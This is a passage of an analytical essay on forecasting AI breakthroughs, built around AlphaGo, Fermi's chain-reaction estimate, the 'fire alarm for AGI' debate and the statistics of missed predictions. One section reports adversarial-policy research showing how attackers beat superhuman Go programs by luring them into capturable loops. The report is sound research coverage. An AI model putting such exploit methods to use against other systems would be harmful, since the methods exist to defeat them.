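A stronger version played 60 anonymous games online before beating Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. That October, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used one network instead of two and learned without human games (World Economic Forum, 2017). After three days of training, it beat an earlier version 100–0. With more training, it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had faced Ke, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020).

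### How far AlphaGo stood above the trend

The straight lines through the earlier record reach an even game between summer 2016 and late 2021. AlphaGo beat Lee only months before the earliest of these dates, which comes from the line that leaves out the slowdown after 2012, and more than five years before the latest, which comes from the line through Crazy Stone's last two years on KGS.

A different measure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) expresses a jump as the number of years of earlier progress it is worth, and counts jumps of more than ten years as substantial. Chess had none between 1984 and 2018. Go is not among the group's 21 finished case studies, but the same approach works roughly with DeepMind's ratings. The next table divides AlphaGo's lead over the 2015 version of Crazy Stone by three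 of the earlier rates of progress, with 230 points counting as one stone:

| Earlier rate | AlphaGo with 1 GPU | With 8 GPUs | With 176 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 stones a year (2008 to 2012) | 0.7 years | 2.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.95 stones a year (2008 to 2014) | 1.2 years | 4.4 years | 5.5 years |
| 0.46 stones a year (Crazy Stone, 2012 to 2014) | 2.4 years | 9.1 years | 11.4 years |

Only one figure exceeds ten years, and it comes from comparing the largest hardware with the slowest earlier rate. The one-GPU column is the least certain, because DeepMind tested that version at two seconds a move instead of five and made 40 parallel searches share the GPU. A program designed for one GPU might have done better.

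The table also relies on the doubtful assumption that ratings and handicap stones measure the same thing. On the handicap scale, Fan Hui was only a little over one stone stronger than the 2014 version of Crazy Stone, so even a program improving at the average rate would have beaten him in 2015. By DeepMind's ratings, the gap was more than four ranks. Games between programs support the larger figure, because the single-machine AlphaGo had about the same rating as Fan and could beat Crazy Stone after giving it a four-stone handicap. Either the handicap matches had made the older programs look stronger than they were, or AlphaGo was especially good at beating programs of their kind.

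Brundage argued in 2016 that a fair comparison must allow for hardware, data and effort. He noted that the one-GPU version of AlphaGo would have ranked only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, and that both Facebook's program and an experimental Zen had improved since DeepMind made its comparison. By January 2016 the experimental Zen, reportedly helped by neural networks, had briefly reached 7 dan on KGS. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, but not clearly ahead of one that accounted for its extra resources. In *Performance Trends in AI*, a review of several fields, srconstantin (2017) likewise found no clear evidence that deep learning had beaten the trend in Go.

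These adjustments are reasonable for judging how much the algorithms had improved. They do less to defend Coulom's forecast, because Levinovitz had asked him when a machine would win, on any hardware and at any expense. A forecast of that event has to include the chance that a rich company will fund the attempt.

### Method, money and secrecy

On a single machine, the networks account for all of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs. But the networks need GPUs to run quickly, so the lead can't be split into one part due to the method and another due to the hardware. Earlier programs had no networks to run on GPUs, so GPUs would not have helped them. Going from one GPU to eight raised AlphaGo's rating by about 700 points. Increasing that to 176 GPUs, with 25 times as many CPUs, added only another 250.

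The single-machine version of AlphaGo was rated almost exactly level with Fan Hui, so a match between them in October 2015 would have been close. Google's extra machines added the last 250 points, enough that AlphaGo would usually win.

Money mattered even more before the match. Training the published networks took 50 GPUs about four weeks, or about 1,450 GPU-days, compared with four GPU-days for Clark and Storkey's, not counting the computing used to generate 30 million games for the value network. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, while one or two worked on Facebook's program. Spending was larger still for the 2017 version. Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) cites an OpenAI estimate that training AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much computing as the image-recognition network of 2012. Cheaper chips explain little of that increase, because the price of computing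 was falling tenfold only every four to twelve years, according to AI Impacts.

People dispute how new AlphaGo's method was. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, says that AlphaGo contained "a very small amount of innovation relative to previous AI technology" and yet broke the trend in Go. DeepMind's measurements partly support him, since guiding the search with a move-predicting network, an idea already published, contributed more of the gain than the new value network did. They also show that a modest change in technique can matter a great deal when it removes the main obstacle. An earlier study, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), had found that better algorithms usually bring gains in small steps, and that those gains were 50 to 100 percent as large as the gains from better hardware.

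Secrecy made AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui look more sudden. For nearly sixteen weeks after the match, outsiders kept forecasting something that had already happened, as Coulom did in December. They had also missed the months of improvement before it. DeepMind's published program was at about Pachi's level in December 2014, so reaching professional strength took around ten months. That was very fast even for people inside the company, who could watch it happen.

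If Google had not worked on Go, the breakthrough would probably still have come well before 2024. Facebook and the makers of Zen were already gaining ranks with the same basic method, and Coulom was about to adopt it. Google's spending brought the date forward, perhaps by a few years.

### What "superhuman" means in Go

Grace dates superhuman Go to 2017, partly by inference, because Ke Jie's three losses do not prove that AlphaGo was better than him overall. The October version won 89 percent of its games against the May version, which Ke had faced. She reasons that the October version would therefore beat Ke more than half the time if the May version could beat him in more than 11 percent of games. This assumes that strength can be ranked on a single scale, so that if the October version was well above the May version and Ke was near the May version, the October version was also above Ke.

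Later work showed that even superhuman Go programs could be beaten. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available program stronger than any human player. It won more than 97 percent of the games, although it did not play Go well. It led KataGo into serious blunders, most famously by getting it to build a closed loop of stones and then capturing the loop. The same method worked on other superhuman programs. Human experts learned it and could then beat such programs consistently without a computer's help. Nobody outside DeepMind could try it on AlphaGo, because the company never released the program.

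KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that this lowered attackers' success rate and made the weakness harder to exploit, but did not remove it. A retrained attacker won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The developer added more positions in February 2024, but another attacker, which built a larger loop, beat the May 2024 version, winning 56 percent of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions for each move.

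In ordinary play, programs have a real but limited lead over humans. The leading professional Shin Jin-seo reportedly beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, apparently without any such trick. "Superhuman" is therefore accurate if it means that a program beats the best players when both sides try to play good Go, but not if it means that no person can beat the program. Levinovitz had asked Coulom only when a machine would win without a handicap, so these weaknesses do not change the verdict on his forecast. If Levinovitz had instead asked when people would no longer be able to beat the best programs, the question could not have been settled in 2017, because human experts were still beating them five years later.

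## How the cases were used to argue about AI, 2013 to 2026

In October 2017, the month DeepMind published its AlphaGo Zero paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that there would be no fire alarm for AGI. He had been using Fermi's ten percent estimate in arguments about AI since 2013. Other writers later used the same few cases to make similar arguments, and critics questioned both the history and the lessons those writers drew from it.

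### The argument of the 2017 essay

The essay's title comes from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke drifted into the room. A student sitting alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but only 10 percent of the time beside two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone stays calm and takes the others' calm as reassurance. He thinks a fire alarm helps mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. His argument about AGI runs roughly as follows:

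1. A breakthrough usually seems far off until shortly before it happens, even to the people who make it.
2. The date depends on what the best-informed group knows. Most experts know less, so their own sense of how much remains to be done is weak evidence.
3. Experts judge the distance by how hard the work is with today's tools, although better tools will make it easier.
4. People will be able to explain away any early sign of AGI, so no sign will bring general agreement that it is time to act.
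5. Anyone who waits for that agreement will therefore probably start too late.

None of this implies that AGI is near. Yudkowsky grants that people who called powered flight decades away were sometimes right, but he claims that researchers say "decades" whether or not it is true. Similarly, when someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, the correct forecast before every roll is an average of 20 more rolls. The forecast is the same before the last roll, so it never gives any warning.

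The value of an expert's reassurance depends on how often experts would give it if they were wrong. Suppose you think AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving within five years, and experts tell you it is decades away. If they would say so 95 percent of the time when it is far off and 90 percent of the time when it is near, your estimate should fall to 19 percent. If they would say so 30 percent of the time when it is near, it should fall to about 7 percent. Yudkowsky believes real experts are closer to the first case, and his main historical evidence is Fermi and the Wright brothers.

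Yudkowsky also described a conference panel at which most of the speakers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them from the audience to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one speaker named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another named a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences containing a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60 percent, and within months a paper reported up to 70 percent. Yudkowsky concluded from the silence that the panel's confidence did not come from any model of future progress.

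He repeated an argument from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, to people who thought it was too early to start work. Russell argued that if astronomers saw an alien ship that would land in thirty years, we would start thinking about it immediately.

### What Yudkowsky drew from AlphaGo

Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo as a possible sign that AGI was near, and did not mention Coulom's forecast. He thought Deep Blue had mostly shown that a computer could win at chess with narrow methods. AlphaGo impressed him more because it applied fairly general techniques to Go. He concluded that existing methods would go further towards general intelligence than he had expected, and that the human brain's learning ability was easier to match than he had thought. But he did not know whether a computer champion at Go meant that AGI was ten years away, and wrote that finding out would require statistics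 from a thousand Earths.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who accepted the essay's main conclusion, pointed out in *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models* that on some views of AI, Go, poker and other well-defined contests had simply turned out to be easier than expected, so AlphaGo's win should barely change anyone's estimate of when AGI would arrive. AlphaGo's design gives some support to both this reading and the essay's. Its networks used methods that had already worked on images, but it also learned by playing itself, which was possible only because Go has exact rules and a clear winner. This disagreement between two informed people fits Yudkowsky's claim that any sign would be open to dispute.

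Coulom's forecast would have served Yudkowsky's essay better than Fermi's because it included a date, was published beforehand, and came from a leader in the field. Coulom was still doubtful after AlphaGo had secretly beaten Fan Hui, which supports Yudkowsky's point that even leading experts can be unaware of what the best-informed group knows. However, Michael Bowling and Miles Brundage expected faster progress without inside information, which complicates the argument. Yudkowsky's answer to such exceptions is that nobody could have told them apart from the other forecasters at the time.

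### Rutherford and Szilard as a warning

Russell has used the moonshine remark and Szilard's idea to argue that the insight that makes a technology possible may come only hours after an expert dismisses it. The philosopher Toby Ord tells the same story in his book *The Precipice*, which *Failures in technology forecasting?* quotes at length. Ord concludes that a confident denial by eminent scientists is a reason to doubt a technology, but not "to bet our lives against it".

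The short interval between Rutherford's remark and Szilard's idea makes the story more dramatic than the history. If the usual dating is right, Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction within a day, but he knew of no element that would sustain one. Fission was discovered five years after his idea, and the first reactor was built nine years after it. Nine years is a better measure of the error than one day, though it is still a short time if Rutherford really said that scientists would probably never control atomic energy to commercial benefit.

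The two events were also connected, since the remark had spurred Szilard on. *Failures in technology forecasting?* argues that this makes the timing less surprising and the case weaker evidence. A reader replied that it makes the case stronger, because an expert's denial is even less reassuring if it can spur someone to prove it wrong. The connection means we can't use the one-day gap to estimate how quickly discoveries usually follow denials, but it also gives us another reason not to rely on a denial.

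### How accurate the retellings are

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay overstates Fermi's certainty by giving him "90% confidence" that a chain reaction was impossible, but this is a minor error. A bigger problem is that Yudkowsky uses Fermi to show that inventions seem decades away shortly before they arrive, when Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at ten percent without saying when one might be achieved.

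Yudkowsky also attributes a "fifty years" estimate to Fermi, which would fill that gap if it were genuine. In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that he had not kept the citation, and no source seems to have surfaced since. The remark is suspiciously like one by Wilbur Wright that Yudkowsky quotes just before it. Wright also said fifty years and also succeeded two years later, so Yudkowsky may have mixed them up.

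Such a remark would have fit in among physicists. Badash and colleagues found that in 1939 physicists thought any application of fission was distant, and that if anyone built a weapon it would be the next generation. The public also heard shorter estimates, such as the one in the headline of Time's *Atomic Power in Ten Years?* (1940), though it was phrased as a question. This counts against Yudkowsky's guess that, while the reactor was running, anyone outside the project probably still felt nuclear energy was fifty years away.

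Without the Fermi remark, the essay's only dated forecast by an inventor is Wright's. The source for it is a 1908 speech in which he recalled telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. *Failures in technology forecasting?* suggests that he may have been expressing frustration or embellishing the story. The essay's support for the claim that breakthroughs look distant even to their makers is therefore much weaker than it seems, although Coulom's forecast could strengthen it somewhat.

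Yudkowsky also writes that Rutherford dismissed energy from "atomic fission" in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission, and suggests that Rutherford was reacting to how laborious his work was. Rutherford in fact objected that the method wasted energy. This correction arguably strengthens Yudkowsky's argument, because Rutherford was right about the tools he had and his conclusion was still a poor guide to the next ten years.

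*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* is the most misleading version. It is a page on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The page goes straight from Szilard's idea in 1933 to the conversation with Rabi and Fermi, and says Fermi proposed publishing the idea where anyone could read it, including Germany's "new chancellor, Adolf Hitler". By the time of the conversation, Hitler had been chancellor for six years. Weart separates the two events and notes that Szilard had been working on the problem alone for over five years.

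This error affects the page's conclusion that someone can sometimes recognise that a technology is possible and so know before everyone else that drastic change is coming. In 1933 Szilard had an idea that might work if the right element existed, and by December 1938 he had given up on it. The discovery of fission changed his mind, but by then other physicists could see the possibility too. Fermi had raised it at a meeting in Washington. In a 1954 address reproduced by Columbia University, he recalled that physicists there discussed nuclear power "in semi-jocular earnest".

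By the summer of 1942, a test pile had shown Fermi that a large enough reactor would work, so the page is also wrong to call him a sceptic almost until the reactor ran. Yudkowsky's own 2017 essay is more accurate, saying that Fermi could see how to build it three months beforehand. The difference matters because Fermi's case suggests that experts can see a breakthrough coming once they have something to measure, while the page's account would suggest that even experts with the best evidence cannot.

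The page also makes two smaller errors about the physicists' arguments. It says that Fermi lost the argument over publication, but in the spring of 1939 it was Szilard who lost. It also claims that Fermi's defenders made up the argument that if chain reactions were possible, the Earth would already have exploded, but Otto Frisch reasoned in much the same way at the time.

### Rabi's reply as a rule for action

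Writers often draw two lessons from Fermi's story without separating them. One is that experts' forecasts of new technology are unreliable. The other is Rabi's point that a ten percent chance is not remote if people may die of it, which he illustrated with a doctor's warning about pneumonia. Rabi's point holds even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose an engineer tells a town that it has a ten percent chance of a flood this year, which would cause $50 million of damage. A barrier costs $1 million and would prevent half the damage. The expected saving is the probability multiplied by the damage and by the share prevented:

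| Chance of a flood | Expected loss without the barrier | Expected saving | Worth $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 million | $2.5 million | Yes |
| 4% | $2 million | $1 million | Break-even |
| 1% | $0.5 million | $0.25 million | No |

If the chance of a flood is ten percent, the town should build the barrier, even though the engineer thinks a flood is unlikely and will probably be right. The decision is still sensible if no flood comes.

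The two lessons can conflict. The first relies on accepting an expert's number, as Rabi did when he took Fermi's estimate and showed what followed from it, while the second is that such numbers deserve little trust. An unreliable estimate of ten percent could be too high as well as too low. In the table, the town should still build if the true figure is five percent but not if it is two percent, so it would need some idea of whether the engineer tends to overestimate or underestimate.

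Rabi's rule is also no guide to what to do. In 1939 a physicist who took the danger seriously might have tried to hurry the research, slow it down or keep it secret, and some of those choices could have made things worse. The easiest choice to defend was to find out more, as Szilard and Fermi both did.

Yudkowsky does not want the case for acting on AI risk to rest on small probabilities. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he rejects plans that depend on a one-in-10,000 chance of an enormous payoff. The calculation above shows why someone might accept such a plan. If the flood could cause $100 billion of damage, a one-in-10,000 chance of it would justify spending five times what the barrier costs. Anyone can imagine a larger disaster, so this reasoning would always favor acting on the largest one imagined. Yudkowsky adds that we would run into dozens of such dangers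 and could not panic about all of them.

In the comments he wrote that he would usually ignore a one-off chance of 0.1 percent, but that ten percent was "much too high to drop" from a major strategic decision, though he would be uncomfortable building his life around it. He concluded that Fermi's estimate should have been higher. He also suspected that Fermi would have named a lower figure had he foreseen Rabi's reply. There is no evidence for this, but the worry is reasonable in general, because people who must act on any probability above some threshold have a motive to give a lower estimate.

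The companion website likewise says that a sufficiently remote possibility is not worth thinking about, so Yudkowsky and Soares still need to show that the danger from AI is substantial. Fermi's story can help answer someone who dismisses a ten percent risk, but it can't show that the risk from AI is that high.

### Do people need a fire alarm?

Katja Grace's *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) is the longest reply to the essay. She agreed with about half of it and had no firm view on whether AGI would have an alarm. She objected that people rarely respond to danger the way the essay describes, even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed put even when a real fire alarm rang. She thinks alarms mostly help by waking people up, by giving them something objective to point to, or because someone in authority has already decided that everyone must leave.

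Grace argues that concern about larger dangers usually grows bit by bit. A few people worry early and risk looking foolish, others look into it, and each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. In her example of the ozone layer, a small group of scientists was already concerned when the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for their hypothesis in 1976, and bans on the responsible chemicals followed. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, also began with a few people and led to the Asilomar conference, though other scientists objected until the end.

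Grace's practical advice therefore differs from Yudkowsky's. He wants people to act now because agreement will never come. She thinks they should keep reading the evidence and correct for the embarrassment that makes groups too calm. In her view, someone whose best guess was that no action was needed should not change course merely on learning that there will be no alarm. She also questions how far the experiment shows that groups are too calm, since people who are alone might be too nervous.

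Grace's account fits the history of these risks better than the idea that people fail to act until an alarm sounds. But the process she describes took years for the ozone layer, and it would have to work much faster if AGI followed soon after the first widely accepted warning. In early 2020, Covid spread faster than many governments were willing to act, although plenty of people had warned about it.

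Sarah Constantin, who had reviewed AI performance trends earlier in 2017, replied to the essay within days. She agreed that useful safety work was already possible but expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did. She argued that a lack of evidence for secret progress was still weak evidence against it. New research papers disappointed her about as often as they impressed her, which she would not expect if hidden research were far ahead of published work. Her objection to ignoring public evidence is sensible, but applying it would not have revealed AlphaGo in late 2015.

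Constantin also gave technical reasons. She thought progress on many benchmarks came mainly from more computing power, and programs were very poor at applying what they had learned on one problem to another. She expected AGI to need new theoretical ideas, and was confident that nobody would build it within five to ten years using only concepts published by 2017. She admitted that her guesses about when AGI would arrive contradicted one another. General-purpose language models have since made poor generalisation a much weaker reason to expect a long wait, and more computing power has taken AI further than her argument suggested.

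Mowshowitz defended the panel's silence, arguing that stopping to think was reasonable and did not prove that the speakers had no model. To answer Yudkowsky's question, a speaker had to decide what "very confident" and "impressive" meant, think of many possible achievements and pick the least impressive one. Demis Hassabis was in the room and might have set DeepMind to work on whatever they named.

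He also disputed the idea that a long-range forecast must rest on short-range ones. One reader compared long-range forecasting to climate science, which can predict a trend over decades without predicting next month's weather. A researcher might believe that machine learning will improve rapidly and never lead to AGI. Another reader objected that if no achievement can bring forward such a researcher's date for AGI, nothing can test the belief. That seems right, but anyone who treats every success as a sign that AGI is near should also be willing to count failures as evidence that it is not.

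### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

*Failures in technology forecasting?* accepts much of the 2017 essay's conclusion but doubts that nuclear weapons are a good model for AI. Governments made nuclear research secret early on, and most of the people who worked on the American bomb did not know what their work was for. Harry Truman learned of the bomb only when he became president. But when the reply appeared in 2020, AI companies seemed if anything too open. The public's surprise at Hiroshima is therefore better evidence of how well a wartime government kept a secret than of whether outsiders can recognise a breakthrough from public evidence.

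Companies can also hide results, as DeepMind did with its win over Fan Hui, which weakens the contrast. But DeepMind had published the earlier research that made the win possible, and a competitor at Facebook was making progress with similar methods. Go is probably the better comparison for AI research, because the months of secrecy followed years of public papers.

Another difference is that a reactor has a known threshold. Fermi's group could watch k rise towards 1 and knew what would happen when it got there. Go programmers could use handicaps and ratings to measure how far their programs were from the best humans. AGI has many benchmarks but no agreed score that would show it had been achieved. This makes it harder to forecast whether AGI is near or far off, and limits what AI researchers can learn from Fermi's success at predicting his own reactor.

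The argument continued after the 2025 book, with a review by Clara Collier that focused on how quickly AI would improve. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply defending the book, quotes her as arguing that if progress is continuous, we will have "more than one shot at the goal". In her view, the sudden appearance of the bomb is a poor guide to AI because people could learn from weaker systems before building dangerous ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI that improves itself to leave little time for that. The nuclear case can illustrate a sudden change, but it doesn't settle this disagreement because it doesn't show that AI will develop the same way.

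*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI is unlikely to transform society quickly, even if its abilities grow fast. It compares AI to electricity, which factories took decades to use fully because they had to reorganise their work around it. If that is right, experts could badly misjudge when an invention will arrive without badly misjudging when it will affect society. AlphaGo could beat professionals before most people had heard of it, but no one had to reorganise their work for it to win at Go. The atomic bomb is harder to reconcile with the essay's argument, because the United States used it within weeks of the first test.

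Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attacked the book's whole way of arguing. They run Mechanize, and they write that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. In a passage quoted in *Mechanize Work’s essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer something closer to "an extended metaphor" than an argument, with no theory that data could refute. The complaint has some force against the Fermi story as the companion website tells it, because no later evidence about AI could show that the comparison was wrong. It has less force against the 2017 essay, because anyone can collect experts' past forecasts and check whether they said "decades" as often shortly before a breakthrough as long before it.

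## How much a missed forecast proves

Anyone who collects experts' past forecasts of breakthroughs will find some that missed badly. Even good forecasters sometimes miss badly, so a single miss may show little about the person who made it. How much it shows depends on how unlikely the event was according to the forecast, and on how the collector found the case.

### What chance alone would do

The die example in the replies to the 2017 essay shows how a correct forecast can look foolish. A player waiting to roll a 1 on a twenty-sided die should expect to need 20 more rolls on average, no matter how many have already failed. Just before the 1 comes up, that forecast is 19 rolls too high, although nobody could have made a better one.

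An event's hazard rate is the chance that it happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. For the die it is five percent a roll, no matter how long the player has been rolling. The median wait is shorter than the average because a few very long waits pull the average up. The player has a slightly better than even chance of seeing a 1 within 14 rolls.

If Coulom meant ten years as a median, and the hazard was constant, the chance of a win within t years was

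1 − (1/2)^(t/10)

This comes to about 7 percent for the first year, 9 percent for the 17 months until AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, and 12 percent for the 22 months until it beat Lee Sedol. The same formula gives an 80 percent chance that the win would come between 18 months and 33 years after the forecast, a wider range than most people imagine when they hear "maybe ten years."

An event with a nine percent chance is unlikely in any one case but likely to happen at least once across many unrelated cases. If twenty experts in unrelated fields each gave a correct median of ten years, the chance that at least one of the events would arrive within 17 months is 1 − 0.907^20, or about 86 percent. This calculation requires the fields to be unrelated. If twenty Go programmers had all said ten years in 2014, they would all have been wrong about the same event, and the chance of that would still have been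 only nine percent.

AlphaGo's early win is also weaker evidence for a bolder forecaster than one might expect. If a rival had forecast a median of three years with a constant hazard, a win at 17 months would have been only about 2.7 times as likely under that forecast as under Coulom's median.

Fermi gave the chain reaction a ten percent chance. A rival who gave it fifty percent would have given the actual outcome five times the probability Fermi did, so someone who had trusted the two forecasts equally should now favour the rival's by 5 to 1. If the chain reaction had turned out to be impossible, the result would have favoured Fermi by 9 to 5. A ratio of 5 to 1 is useful evidence, but a single case like this can easily mislead.

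### When the hazard changes

A constant hazard is a fair model when progress depends on one idea that could come at any time, but a poor one when the work has to pass through stages. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, call the first kind of progress "insight" and the second "grind", meaning a lot of hard work and money. They think people predict insight badly but grind fairly well, at least on projects they are not directly involved in. One of their examples of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers then more than 150 years old. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved.

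Stages make a very early success much less likely. Suppose a breakthrough requires several discoveries in a fixed order, each with the same constant hazard, and the median for the whole sequence is still ten years:

| Discoveries needed | Chance that all come within 17 months | Chance that this happens to at least one of twenty independent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 86% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 39% |
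| 3 | 0.7% | 13% |

Computer Go in 2014 was partly like this. Programs still needed a four-stone handicap against top professionals, so a win in the first month was almost impossible, whereas a constant hazard would make the first month the most likely. Coulom's median therefore probably implied a chance well under nine percent of a win by October 2015, which makes the miss stronger evidence against his forecast than the simple calculation suggests. However, some of the stages were already complete. Deep networks had worked on images since 2012, and Google had just bought DeepMind. An expert who did not count these as progress in Go would have overestimated how much was left to do.

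The hazard can also rise steeply. In late 1942 Fermi's reactor had almost no chance of starting until the pile was near its 57th layer, and then it was almost certain to start. Fermi could predict this because he measured the pile every morning.

When the doubt is about whether something is possible at all, each failure should lower the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed. Suppose a player thinks a 20-sided die is equally likely to have a 1 on it or not. The player's chance of a 1 on the first roll is 2.5 percent. After 60 rolls without a 1, the chance that the die has one is about four percent, and the chance of rolling it next is about 0.2 percent. Szilard was in much the same position in December 1938, when he gave up on the chain reaction after his best candidates had failed.

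### How the famous misses became famous

People tell the stories of Fermi and Coulom because the breakthroughs came so soon after their forecasts. These calculations assume instead that the two were picked before anyone knew how their forecasts would turn out. Choosing cases by their outcome can reverse which conclusion the evidence supports.

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred events a ten percent chance, a rival gives each fifty percent, and ten of them happen. Those ten events favour the rival by 5^10, or almost ten million to one. But each of the ninety that did not happen favours the first forecaster by 9 to 5, so the full hundred favour him by about 10^16 to one. Someone who saw only the ten that happened would be nearly certain, wrongly, that the rival was the better forecaster.

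We know of Wilbur Wright's "fifty years" forecast through the same kind of selection. He told the story in a 1908 speech to explain why he had distrusted himself and avoided predictions ever since, and nobody would have asked him for a speech if he had not flown by then. By the calculation used for Coulom, a median of fifty years gives about a three percent chance of success within 28 months, so Wright's miss is harder than Coulom's to attribute to chance, unless he was only voicing frustration.

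The astronomer Simon Newcomb is often cited alongside Rutherford. In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights' first powered flight, Newcomb asked in a magazine article whether flight might be one of the problems "with which man can never cope". He allowed in the same article that the twentieth century might discover forces that would carry people between continents. His doubt was mainly about what the materials and knowledge of 1903 could do, and the Wrights proved him wrong even about that. Rutherford's doubt about atomic energy thirty years later was also mainly about the means of his time, but he was right about them.

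It is just as easy to make a list of experts who expected too much:

| Who and when | What he expected | The position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Homi Bhabha, physicist, 1955 | A method of releasing fusion energy under control within two decades | In 2022 a US laboratory got more energy from fusion fuel than its lasers delivered to it; no power station runs on fusion |
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer, 1965 | Machines able within twenty years to do "any work a man can do" | AI does a lot of office work, but machines still cannot do all human work |
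| Ray Kurzweil, futurist, 1999 | Self-driving cars everywhere by 2019 | Driverless taxis operate in some cities, but people still drive most cars |
| Geoffrey Hinton, deep-learning pioneer, 2016 | Deep learning better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Programs do well at many image-reading tasks, but hospitals still train and employ radiologists |

Some of these forecasts failed more clearly than others. Simon gave a definite date and missed it by more than forty years. Bhabha spoke of a method, and physicists had produced controlled fusion reactions long before 2022, so whether he was right depends on whether he meant a reaction or a useful source of power. Hinton made a forecast about performance and also advised that "people should stop training radiologists now". The advice was bad even on a generous reading of the forecast, because reading images is only part of a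 radiologist's job. He later said he had spoken too broadly.

Muehlhauser (2019) observes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that people who think long-range forecasting works tend to list forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics tend to list forecasts that failed. Lists of misses can likewise support either caution or alarm about AI. A writer can cite Wright, Newcomb, Fermi and Coulom to show that breakthroughs come sooner than experts think, or Bhabha, Simon, Kurzweil and Hinton to show that experts promise too much.

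The two kinds of error also differ in how easily people notice them. When an expert says "not for decades" and is wrong, the breakthrough itself draws attention to the mistake. If the expert is right, nothing happens to remind anyone of the forecast. When an expert promises too much, the date passes and the error goes unnoticed unless someone has kept a record. The roboticist Rodney Brooks tried to avoid this problem with his own forecasts by publishing dated predictions on 1 January 2018 about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, running until 2050. A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks (2019) began marking them in public, leaving even the typing errors in his original post uncorrected. He hoped to mark them every year for 32 years.

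### Collections of AI predictions

An alternative to picking cases is to gather every forecast of a certain kind and score them all. For AI, Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had compiled from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

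The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. They also clustered between 16 and 25 years ahead, a range that included 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the other 33. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that forecasters expect human-level AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

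As the die shows, forecasters can answer "about twenty years" in every decade without being biased. If the yearly probability of an event stays constant and the median wait is twenty years, that answer is right every time until the event happens. Had that probability applied since 1955, there would have been about a 14 percent chance of reaching 2012 without human-level AI. Still, few of the forecasters seem to have reasoned this way. Armstrong and Sotala found that some relied only on their feelings.

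Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and all fifteen had been too early. They could only have failed that way, because nobody had built human-level AI. Forecasts that are too late can't be identified until someone builds it, so a collection made before then can only show errors of optimism.

The paper's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Kurzweil and several others therefore counted as experts in some entries and non-experts in others. Both men accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the forecasters properly,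 the groups differed:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

In the table, the people who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest, though each group is small and the table doesn't show who was right. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) treats this as a source of bias, since people who are optimistic about a field are more likely to join it. It estimates that this bias can make a group's median date around two decades earlier, and that statements people volunteer may be up to another decade earlier than survey answers, because near dates are more likely to be published. These are guesses, but they suggest that published predictions of AGI lean early. Coulom's answer was an exception, since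 he was an expert speaking about his own field and his date was too late.

### Retrospective studies of technology forecasts

The largest studies cover technology in general. In 2012 Carie Mullins, an analyst at The Tauri Group, extended an earlier project for the US Department of Defense. Her team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing.

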